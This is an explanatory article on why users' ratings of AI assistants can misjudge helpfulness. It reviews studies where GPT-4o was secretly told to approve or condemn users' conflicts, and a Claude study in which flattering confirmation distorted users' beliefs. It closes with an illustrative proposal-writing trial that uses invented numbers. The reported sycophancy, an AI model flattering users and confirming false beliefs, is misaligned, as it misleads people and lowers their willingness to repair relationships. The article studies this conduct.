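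In the third experiment, people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Under hidden instructions quoted in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one version of the chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite.

The table shows how the average answers of people who got approval differed from those of people who got disapproval.

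| Experiment | Rated quality of the advice | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, 804 people | +9% | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, advice labelled as human or AI, 801 people | +15% | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, 800 people | +9% | +25% | −10% |

Willingness to repair meant being willing to apologise, act to improve the situation and change one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Those who had received approval were also more willing to use the same adviser again, by 13% in the first and third experiments.

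The second experiment also shows that ratings may not reflect how much advice affects people. People rated the same advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people's dislike of being told they were wrong. Similarly, criticism may have raised the number of apologies as much as approval lowered it.

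The results for real conflicts are also harder to interpret as harm, because the chatbot took its assigned side whatever had happened, and some participants had presumably done nothing wrong. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point because many outside readers had already judged them. In all three experiments, the researchers measured what people intended immediately afterwards, not what they later did.

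### Bad timing, effort and agreement

Ratings may be misleading partly because people give them before they can see the benefit. In the writing experiment, participants rated the assistant before they wrote the better prompts and took the memory test. They had already finished the first document but had no other version to compare it with. Those who had used the panels later wrote prompts with clearer goals and smaller steps, but they reported only the smaller steps. Participants rated helpfulness only once, so nobody knows whether the rating would have risen later. The regretted messages in the Claude study suggest that early ratings can miss harm too.

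Another reason for the lower rating is that effort is unpleasant. The writing experiment supports this well, because people who used the panels reported more frustration and more difficulty with prompting and keeping track of ideas. The extra workload largely disappeared in the second task, when the panels were gone. Since these people also felt less in control, the experiment can't show how much of the lower rating came from effort alone.

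People don't always object to extra work. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that prompts people to ask a chatbot more specific questions. Its users often found the pause productive, though the paper also reports a short learning curve. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), one assistant gave people alerts during an urgent task and left them to work out what the alerts referred to. They rated it helpful in 92.9% of scenes, compared with 83.8% for a more explicit assistant, and found it no more demanding. Users may mind effort less when they can see at once what it is for.

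The writing experiment didn't test how agreeing with users affects ratings, because its planning panels asked questions and passed no judgement on the user. The strongest evidence on agreement comes from Cheng and colleagues, who assigned approval or disapproval at random. The Claude study is consistent with their result, since flattering confirmation was the most common way Claude distorted beliefs, but it can't isolate the cause.

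The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. If the problem is timing, a company can ask for the rating later. If the problem is effort, it can make the work easier or its purpose clearer. Neither change would necessarily help if the problem is agreement, because someone a chatbot has wrongly convinced may stay convinced. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on a false belief still held it, so many of them would probably have given a good rating weeks later.

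### What the ratings get right

A rating is still a reasonable measure of how people experienced a product. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) studied 110 people who rated an AI's suggestions while writing about gratitude. Those who liked more of the suggestions also reported a better experience, but their ratings were not significantly related to short-term changes in well-being.

People's sense of how well they did can also be somewhat informative. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), how well players of a game felt they had done correlated moderately with their score (0.41).

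Effort also matters. The planning panels took more than 11 extra minutes and raised GPT-5.4's score by less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. That may be worthwhile for a proposal that decides a budget, but for a routine memo the quicker assistant is probably more helpful. Even the lower rating was 4.40 out of 5.

Users also notice faults that outsiders can't see. Some users in the writing experiment disliked having to specify everything at the start. Others said they lacked the expertise to choose between aims, such as being persuasive or appealing to emotion. They wanted easier ways to revise, including a way to lock finished sentences. Someone who grades only the finished document would learn none of this, and LLM judges can overlook even users' explicit corrections.

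Finally, some people may knowingly prefer to let an AI decide. Sharma and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation for the high approval rates. A company that overrides such a preference needs better evidence than its own opinion of what is good for the user.

### Measuring the result later

Suppose a company's employees use an AI assistant to write project proposals. The current version drafts a proposal at once, and a new one asks planning questions first. The company could compare them like this:

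1. Assign each employee to one version at random for eight weeks. If people switched between versions, habits from one would carry over to the other.
2. Choose the main outcome in advance, such as whether a manager sends the proposal back for major changes. The managers shouldn't know which version the employee used.
3. Ask how helpful the assistant was right after the draft, and again after the manager's decision.
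4. Record the time spent on the draft and on any later changes.
5. At the end, have everyone write one proposal without AI, and have graders score it without knowing which group the writer was in.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Drafts at once | Asks questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, right after the draft | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Helpfulness, after the decision | 4.4 | 4.5 |
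| Minutes to the first draft | 16 | 28 |
| Proposals sent back | 40% | 25% |

The second rating tests whether the first came too early. Here it reverses the order, which would support that explanation. The company can also calculate when the extra effort pays off:

break-even repair time = extra minutes per draft ÷ drop in the share sent back = 12 ÷ 0.15 = 80 minutes

If a returned proposal takes two hours to fix, the average total time is 64 minutes with the current version (16 + 0.40 × 120) and 58 minutes with the new one (28 + 0.25 × 120). If it takes half an hour, the averages are 28 and 35.5 minutes, so the current version is quicker overall, as the first rating suggested.

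For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 25%, the company would need about 150 people per version, and for a drop from 40% to 35%, nearly 1,500. A popular chatbot can collect that many thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings quickly, but this test takes two months. A company that retrains its model every few hours, as Cursor can, would have replaced the model many times before it had the results. The test is better suited to lasting design choices, such as whether to ask questions first, than to every new version of a model.

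People who drop out can bias the result. Suppose 30% of employees with the new version turn the questions off. The other 70% are probably more patient and may write better proposals anyway, so comparing only them with everyone in the other group would make the new version look too good. The company should count every employee in the group it assigned them to. The managers' decisions are useful here because the company already has them on record, whereas the memory test in the writing experiment lost half its participants.

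Comparing the final proposals written without AI also depends on random assignment. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. But people who found the puzzles harder may have been more likely to ask for help. A test at the start reduces this problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) used one and found no significant difference between people who later used AI in different ways. Those who asked it for direct answers did worse afterwards than on the first test. They may still have differed from the others in ways the test didn't measure, such as how much they wanted to learn.

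Choosing an outcome to measure is much harder for personal advice. A company could ask users two weeks later whether they had spoken to the other person, how it went and whether they would follow the same advice again. But a user who ended a friendship on bad advice might report being happy with it. Independent readers could judge whether the advice was fair, but they would have heard only the user's side.
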